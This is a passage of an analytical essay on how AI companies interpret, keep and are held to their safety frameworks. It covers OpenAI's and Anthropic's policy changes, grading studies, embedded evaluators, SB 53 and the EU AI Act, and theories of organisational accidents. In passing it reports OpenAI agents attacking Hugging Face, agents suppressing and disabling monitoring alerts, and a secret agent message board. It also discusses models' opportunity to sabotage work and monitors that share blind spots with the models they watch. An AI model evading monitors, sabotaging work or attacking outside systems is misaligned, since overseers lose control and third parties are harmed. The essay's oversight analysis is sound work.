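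It is also unclear whether OpenAI then followed its rule for Critical models. Some work on Astra continued in August under the company's strictest security requirements. If those requirements count as the Critical standard, OpenAI had specified one and could continue; otherwise, it should have halted. OpenAI also said in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. Eleven days after finding that Astra might have reached it, the company still described the update as future work. OpenAI had not promised to update the framework by then, but the expectation was reasonable, and meeting it might have prevented this dispute.

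If California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack depends on the company's framework, a judgment might show how a court interprets a rule that a developer wrote for itself.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Companies can also change the text of their policies. In April 2025 OpenAI added a section to its framework allowing it to lower its own requirements in a field if another developer releases a High or Critical model in that field without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

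OpenAI's reason is that a rival's unprotected model raises the danger whatever OpenAI does, so its own safeguards then prevent less harm. An invented example shows when this is true. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 per cent of attackers and the rival's stop 60 per cent. If success against one company is independent of success against the other, an attacker who tries both succeeds with probability

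1 − 0.95 × 0.60,

or 43 per cent. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards until they stopped only 61 per cent, the figure would rise to about 63 per cent. But if everyone who can get past OpenAI's safeguards can also get past the rival's, it is 40 per cent either way, and the stricter safeguards achieve nothing. The truth is probably somewhere between, and OpenAI would be the one estimating it.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports the AI critic Gary Marcus's view that the clause shows competition, rather than safety, governs OpenAI's decisions. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, saw an accelerating race to the bottom. The third condition should slow such a race, because OpenAI's standards cannot fall below its rival's. They could still fall to just above those of the least careful developer. In the example, the third condition would permit 61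 per cent, and the only obstacle would be the word "meaningfully" in the first condition.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the section, despite doubting that OpenAI would stay more protective than its rivals. It argues that a promise to announce any reduction is better than no promise, and that the section might make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. This seems right, as long as OpenAI uses the section openly. A company under pressure could instead reinterpret its existing requirements, which would not require an announcement.

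Another change in the same revision attracted less notice. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models (versions trained further for a particular purpose). OpenAI had left this change out of its summary, so readers had to find it before they could debate it. Adler accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall to see an update.

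Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) conclude, in the words of their title, that "The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation". Parts of the framework support this conclusion. The safeguards for each threshold appear under the heading "guidelines", and OpenAI's leadership may reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. But OpenAI also wrote that models that reach the High capability threshold "must have" sufficient safeguards before deployment. That is a real requirement, and OpenAI's discretion lies mostly in deciding which safeguards are sufficient.

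### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic had described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would stop if its safeguards fell short. On 24 February 2026 it removed that commitment and turned many of the stronger safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, give the company's reasons for replacing the commitment. If Anthropic paused and others did not, less careful developers would take the lead, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The old policy had also attached such severe consequences to its thresholds that staff had an incentive not to declare them crossed. In place of the commitment, Anthropic offered regular Risk Reports, a public list of safety goals and a promise to match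 competitors' better safeguards where the cost was similar. It did not lower the protections already in place.

Critics answer that the commitment lasted only until it might have required a sacrifice. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible alarm, whereas a report in which the company calls the risk too high and then justifies going ahead would probably draw less attention. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitment but not the new reports.

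It is uncertain how firm the old commitment was. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to cases where any competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Few readers seem to have noticed the exception, and Anthropic did not correct those who thought the commitment was unconditional.

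Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the change and became more positive. They say Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, kept it and used the exception when the time came, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last, because using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

One change is more suspicious because of its timing. Earlier in February, Anthropic had found it difficult to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of a junior AI researcher. The new policy dropped that threshold, along with the requirement to make a full case for safety once a model crossed it. The remaining threshold for automated research, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, is much higher.

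But Anthropic also added a threshold for models that have the opportunity to sabotage important work. It believes that several of its past models already meet this threshold, so avoiding thresholds was probably not its only aim. However, it made the consequence lighter, and must now describe such a model's abilities and how it monitors the model. On balance, Anthropic seems to have exchanged demanding duties for lighter ones that it expects to perform. It announced the change, so this was not a deviation from its policy, but anyone who had relied on the old promise got less than they had expected.

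### Telling interpretation from evasion

A company can reach the same interpretation of a policy honestly or evasively, so outsiders have to look at how it got there. It helps to ask whether the company wrote the interpretation down before it had to make the decision, whether someone without a stake in the answer chose it, and whether the company has applied the same approach at least once against its own interests.

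The answer to the second question is no in all four disputes. Gallagher notes that no independent body settles such disputes before a model ships. The table covers the other two questions.

| Dispute | When the company gave its reading | What it decided against its own interest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | On the day of the launch | It rated the model High in cybersecurity without proof |
| Risk tiers | After the complaint, in general terms | Nothing known |
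| Claude Mythos Preview | On the day of the announcement for the weapons threshold, and apparently never for "public deployment" | It published a discussion that the narrowest reading did not require |
| Critical level | Not when asked in July | It treated Astra as possibly Critical and paused some training |

By this test, the missing tiers look worst. The other three cases are mixed, and the companies' costly decisions count in their favour. No company can foresee every ambiguity, so an interpretation that appears on launch day is not proof of bad faith, but the people who chose it knew which interpretation would delay the product.

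It would be a mistake simply to count how often a company's readings favour it. Suppose an honest interpreter picks the convenient reading half the time and an evasive one always does. Four convenient readings in a row are then

1 / 0.5⁴,

or 16 times as likely from the evasive interpreter. But watchdogs complain about convenient readings and seldom hear of the others. If an honest company had interpreted its rules 40 times, 20 of those readings might have been convenient, and the public disputes would all come from those 20.

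When a company interprets its policy against its own interests and nobody demanded that it do so, the interpretation is therefore better evidence than a list of disputes, provided the company really gave something up. Outsiders learn more when a company delays a finished model for a month than when it adds a paragraph to a system card. Companies could make the comparison fairer by publishing their interpretations as they make them, including the inconvenient ones.

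## What holds subunits to the policy

Outsiders see only the interpretations that a company publishes, and little of what it does to keep its promises. They can still grade the promises themselves and look for published evidence that the company has kept them, as two groups of researchers did in 2025.

### Scores for promises and frameworks

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. The commitments included testing models for dangers and protecting unreleased model weights, the files of numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each of the 16 companies, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two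 of the researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (about 76 per cent), and the whole group settled the rest.

OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent). The average was 53 per cent, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, got 13 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where three of them got two of the three points, two seem to have got one, and eleven got none. That makes an average of 17 per cent. (The paper also gives 22.9 per cent, which does not fit its other figures.)

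A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company could protect its model weights well but not publish how, because the details could help a thief. The companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments. A point can also mislead. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and pictures, but half of the 16 did not make models that produce either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents people from detecting child exploitation there.

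Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI developers manage risk. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave equal weight to how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs itself. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

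Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and the median for the 12 companies was 18. The researchers call their standard aspirational, so low scores were to be expected. But some of the low scores also reflect what companies chose to leave out, because a company that copied the best provision any of the 12 had written on each point would have scored 54 per cent.

OpenAI's scores of 83 per cent and 33 per cent are compatible because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues asked whether the company had published something that addressed a fairly modest promise, while Stelling and colleagues compared its framework with what one might expect of a nuclear power station. Both groups acknowledge that they did not check what staff did. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI got credit for a framework that promised to share test results, even though it had released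 Grok 4 without sharing them. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

The cooker firm from the earlier examples would score well on both scales if its brochure described the head of safety in enough detail. Somebody would have to visit the warehouse, or a worker there would have to complain, for anyone to learn that its software operates regardless of her decisions.

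### Patrols and alarms

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two kinds of oversight in 1984 to explain why the American Congress seemed to neglect the agencies it had set up. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative to catch and discourage violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to spot violations, such as access to information and the right to go to court, and steps in when they complain.

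McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had not neglected oversight but had sensibly relied on alarms. Patrols use up time on conduct that bothers nobody, and they miss most violations because inspectors see only a sample. With alarms, other people do most of the searching. A legislator who answers a complaint also gets credit for doing so.

Alarms work best when a violation hurts someone who can tell where the harm came from. If a cooker bursts, for example, its owner knows where to complain. Alarms work less well for AI developers, who do some of their riskiest work before anyone outside has used the model. If the harm is a catastrophe, the first complaint comes too late to prevent it. Before then, only employees are likely to know that something is wrong.

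Suppose five employees see a breach of policy, and each has a 20 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.8⁵,

or about 67 per cent. If fear of losing their jobs halves each person's chance of reporting, the figure falls to about 41 per cent. If the company also divides up information so that only one of them sees the breach, it falls to 10 per cent. In practice people may not decide independently, since each may assume that one of the others has already spoken.

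Someone also has to act on warnings. Two OpenAI employees say they told top executives about gaps in monitoring months before the attack on Hugging Face, and that the company added no further security.

A patrol raises the chance of detection in the agency condition, provided staff cannot predict where the inspectors will look. It does not depend on anyone's courage, but inspectors need access to the building and enough knowledge to recognise a violation.

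### Reporting channels and audits

Anthropic's policy of May 2025, the version that Stelling and colleagues marked, promised that staff could report suspected breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promised to protect them from retaliation and not to use contracts that could discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic and G42 scored highest for this, with 90 per cent. OpenAI got 25 per cent because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not commit to protecting whistleblowers from retaliation. Most of the others got 10 per cent or less.

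Sending complaints to the Responsible Scaling Officer is a little awkward because the officer shares the final decision on releases and may have approved the release in question. Anthropic partly dealt with this by promising a route to the board for complaints about the officer's conduct. Anonymity also has limits, since the officer may easily guess who wrote a report if only three people knew the facts.

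Companies in other industries usually have internal auditors, who inspect managers' work and report to the board. Seven of the 12 frameworks, including OpenAI's, did not mention internal audit. G42 promised a yearly external audit. Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

A review of procedure would have caught the round of tests that Anthropic finished three days late. It would probably have caught little at NASA before the Challenger accident, because an auditor there would have had to ask whether the joint was safe. METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports over the past year come closer to addressing that kind of question.

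None of the 12 frameworks included a promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic has since made such a promise to one evaluator.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to letting independent evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this. Until recently, outside testers often received a model shortly before its release, which was too late to catch anything like the attack on Hugging Face. Safety also depends on things that testers cannot learn from the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it. Apollo Research does this kind of work and gains if companies accept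 the argument, but the argument fits what happened at OpenAI.

Both companies now have evaluators in place or under contract, on quite different terms. The table compares METR's team at Anthropic with Apollo Research's team at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
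| Access | Tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, records and staff, for four stated topics |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves employees in advance |
| Publishing | No prior approval, with redactions only in narrow categories | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |

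CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, privileged information and some details of model design among the things Anthropic may redact. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, METR can say publicly that it thinks Anthropic has cut too much, as long as it does not reveal what was cut. Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of access, with only METR at the top. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at the bottom and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

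OpenAI has agreements with three assessors besides Apollo Research. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement thezvi compares to contract work.

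Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

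The rule about unapproved employees matters more than it may seem to. An evaluator who works in the building can look for problems himself and also hear about them from worried employees. OpenAI's terms let Apollo Research do much of the looking but make it less likely to hear from employees, because an employee who fears his managers is unlikely to speak to an evaluator who has to tell them first.

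These terms fall short of the access that Altman promised. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI links the work to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which it accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. That promise is weaker than Altman's, and OpenAI may well be keeping it. OpenAI titled its announcement *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, so it would be premature to call Altman's pledge broken. If a second phase has the same terms, it would be hard to deny that the pledge was broken.

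Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a government that can punish the bank, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and its main power is to publish. Examiners with legal powers also miss things. Federal examiners were working inside JPMorgan when its traders built up their huge position in 2012, but Senate investigators found that the bank had left data on the portfolio out of its routine reports to the examiners. At Wells Fargo, examiners knew in 2010 of some 700 staff complaints about colleagues gaming the sales targets, but did not follow them up properly.

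### What the law requires

American states have moved ahead of Congress in regulating AI developers. California's SB 53 is in force, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. In Europe, the EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. Companies can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which sets out the steps in much more detail than the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

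| Law | Main duties | Who enforces it | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days; protect certain whistleblowers | The state's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours | The state's attorney general, with a new office to oversee developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
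| AI Act and its code (EU) | Give the EU's AI Office a framework and a report on each model; use outside evaluators in most cases; report serious incidents | The European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger |

The European fine is much larger. For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, 3 per cent of turnover is $600 million, while California's $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue. California could fine the company for several violations at once, but would need hundreds to get near the European figure. A small fine may still matter if a finding of guilt embarrasses the company or helps others sue it.

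SB 53 also requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers and to tell them each month what the company has done about a report. The law protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer in another department who noticed a breach might have to rely on older, more general laws.

No one has announced a fine for the alleged breaches of SB 53. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but on the grounds of public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Public nuisance is an old claim that concerns the danger someone creates, regardless of what they promised. The state is asking the court to order changes at OpenAI and take away any profits from the practices it objects to, which could cost the company far more than $1 million.

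The case also shows how much enforcement depends on information. California served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In its complaint, the state says the company answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (quoted in Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to do so. A court may settle the dispute, but for now the state has to request records of incidents without knowing how many there were.

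### Do penalties reward vague policies?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own policies gives them a reason to write policies too vague to break. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for four weeks, another promises to test "as appropriate", and both launch a model after one week of testing. Only the first has broken its policy, although customers of both face the same danger. A third developer's lawyer will probably advise it to promise as little as possible.

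There are some signs of this. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI removed specific capability thresholds from a draft of its framework before publishing the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds. California had not yet enacted SB 53, so its fines cannot have been the whole reason, but the vaguer text required less of xAI. Anthropic has a separate framework for its legal duties, but the researchers graded its voluntary policy because they found it more comprehensive.

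Legislators can set a minimum for what a framework covers. SB 53 lists subjects that a framework must address, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, and risks from models used inside the company. A developer that left one out would break the law. The European code goes into more detail. But a list of subjects does not determine what a developer must say about each one. A developer must publish a threshold, for example, but can set it so high that no model will reach it for years.

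Outside auditors could close more of the gap. Stelling and colleagues point out that an audit can hold a company to account even where its public promises are loose, because auditors can look at what the company does. An auditor who saw the developer in the example test for one week could say that a week was too short, whatever "as appropriate" might mean. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, but not to hire any. The European code requires outside evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The reply is therefore persuasive about a law that requires both minimum content and a real audit, and Europe has so far come closer to that than California.

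### Two theories of safety

All these measures are meant to make people follow the policy. Researchers who study dangerous organisations disagree about how much safety that can buy.

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied why air traffic control, a nuclear power station and American aircraft carriers had so few serious accidents. On a carrier, a crew that includes many people barely out of school lands jets on a moving deck, and much of the crew leaves every few years. The researchers credited leaders who put safety first and funded it, backups for both people and equipment, and constant training. Authority also moved to whoever knew most at that moment, and even the most junior sailor on deck could stop a landing if he saw something wrong. Their explanation became known as high-reliability theory.

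The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he argued that two properties make a system dangerous. One is complexity, meaning that its parts can affect each other in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see. The other is tight coupling, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. He thought that small failures in a system with both properties would sooner or later combine into a large one, and that good management could make this rarer but not rule it out. Managers also face contradictory demands, because operators need freedom to deal with surprises but must strictly follow a central plan when there is no time to think.

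The two sides disagree most clearly about backups. Suppose a safeguard fails one time in 100. Two independent safeguards fail together one time in 10,000. But if one time in 1,000 some single event disables both, they fail together with probability of about

0.001 + 0.0001,

or 11 times in 10,000. That is eleven times as often as the designers expected. A backup also adds parts that can go wrong. In 1966 a metal plate that engineers had installed as a safety feature in a reactor near Detroit came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

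### Sagan's test

Scott Sagan, who uncovered the Vandenberg launch, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety*. He studied American nuclear weapons, a case that should have favoured high-reliability theory. The armed forces had money, discipline and every reason to be careful, and no weapon had ever exploded by accident or started a war.

That record could not settle the matter, just as 24 safe flights could not show that the shuttle was safe, so Sagan looked at near misses. If the Berkeley researchers were right, he would find few serious ones, backups that contained them, and organisations that learned from them. If Perrow was right, he would find that some backups had caused trouble themselves and that people had hidden or explained away what had happened.

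He found much of what Perrow would have expected. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin the alarm was wrongly wired, and it sent pilots running to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove out and flashed his lights to stop them.

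Another of his cases concerned the bomber that crashed in Greenland in 1968. It was assigned to circle above an early-warning radar station at Thule so that, if the station fell silent, commanders could find out whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. The backup created a new way to get a false warning, because if the bomber had crashed into the station and one of its bombs had exploded, the radar, the bomber and the sensors that detected nuclear explosions would all have pointed to a Soviet attack. The organisations also didn't reliably learn from incidents, since nobody investigated the launch at Vandenberg.

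Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the history better. La Porte complained that Sagan had tested a straw man, because the Berkeley group had described organisations that did unusually well and had never claimed that good management makes accidents impossible. This is a fair point about what they wrote, but it brings their position much closer to Perrow's. A stronger objection is that none of the near misses in Sagan's book became a disaster. The officer in Wisconsin reached the runway in time, and a single success does not show whether training or luck was responsible.

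### Where AI developers fit

The systems in which AI developers test their models seem complex in Perrow's sense. OpenAI's sandboxes, for example, all shared the weaknesses of a common package store. According to Johnson, METR told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. The AI monitors may also share weaknesses with the models they watch, and so tend to miss the same things.

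AI agents also present a difficulty that neither theory was meant to address. Unlike a reactor, an agent can look for weaknesses in its safeguards and exploit them. According to California's complaint, as the Associated Press reports it, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Designers of backups usually hope that failures will be independent, but that hope is hard to justify with such agents.

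Perrow's theory suggests loosening the coupling between parts of a system as a remedy. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause work within 30 minutes of a serious alert does this by giving people time to think before one failure leads to another.

High-reliability theory has also been influential, mainly through the argument that AI developers lack the necessary culture. Many developers hope to use each generation of models to help make the next one safe, and to stop if the next one looks too dangerous. This works only if people throughout the company are ready to stop, and critics doubt that they are. Precautions slow researchers down, managers do not know what to do with idle teams, and engineers who dislike a pause can take their knowledge to a rival. Culture also changes slowly. One group of Iowa hospitals that adopted high-reliability methods reported a large fall in serious accidents,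 but over about eight years. On this view, safety has to be among a developer's two or three main aims, because lower priorities will give way to launch dates.

Some people reply that aircraft carriers and power stations are the wrong model, because they repeat familiar operations with familiar machines. The designers of computer chips and self-driving cars build something new each time, and a serious mistake can ruin them. They often have a separate team to find faults, sometimes larger than the design team, and the designers of self-driving cars let them onto more roads only as the evidence improves. An AI developer could copy these practices more easily than the habits of a carrier's crew.

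Others think that careful cultures come from outside pressure, and that it is futile to expect a company to develop one alone. Many regulated factories employ a quality engineer who must approve every change, and some industries let any worker halt a job they think is unsafe. Regulation isn't sufficient, though, since banks are among the most heavily regulated firms, and both JPMorgan and Wells Fargo had serious failures.

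The pauses of 2026 count against the claim that AI developers will never stop valuable work. But OpenAI made its long pauses only after the attack on Hugging Face, not when staff found the agents' message board. An aircraft carrier's crew would have treated the message board as a warning of an accident.

### Evidence from other fields

Random inspection has some of the best evidence behind it. California's workplace safety agency randomly picks some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. In a 2012 study, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared inspected firms with similar, eligible firms that the agency had not picked, and found that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent.

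How well an audit works depends a lot on who chooses and pays the auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire their own auditors to measure pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues arranged for some factories to get randomly assigned auditors, paid from a common fund, while other inspectors rechecked a sample of the readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories began to pollute less. AI developers still choose their own evaluators, though Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

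Rewards seem to encourage whistleblowers. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In health care, where an employee who exposes a fraud against the government can often claim part of the money recovered, employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. SB 53 protects whistleblowers but does not pay them.

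The evidence on safety routines is mixed. When eight hospitals in different countries introduced a surgical checklist, deaths after operations fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent. After Ontario told its hospitals to use surgical checklists, deaths fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which could easily have been chance. Perhaps the eight hospitals trained their teams better, or some staff in Ontario ticked the boxes without doing the checks. An AI developer that copies a procedure from a safer industry could also find that it makes little difference.

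Coded locks need less evidence of this kind, since an officer without the code cannot use the weapon unless the code is easy to guess, such as all zeros. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer is the system OpenAI is building to stop a test automatically when nobody answers an alert.

Most of these measures have not been tested at AI developers. In the pilot described in CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, outside researchers found weaknesses that OpenAI says it has fixed, which suggests that embedded evaluators can help. Nobody appears to have shown that reporting channels, compliance reviews or fines change what a developer's staff do. There are too few leading developers for an experiment like the one in Gujarat, but a single developer starts many test runs. It could let an outside evaluator inspect a random sample of them and see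 whether the teams that might be inspected next start following the rules more closely.
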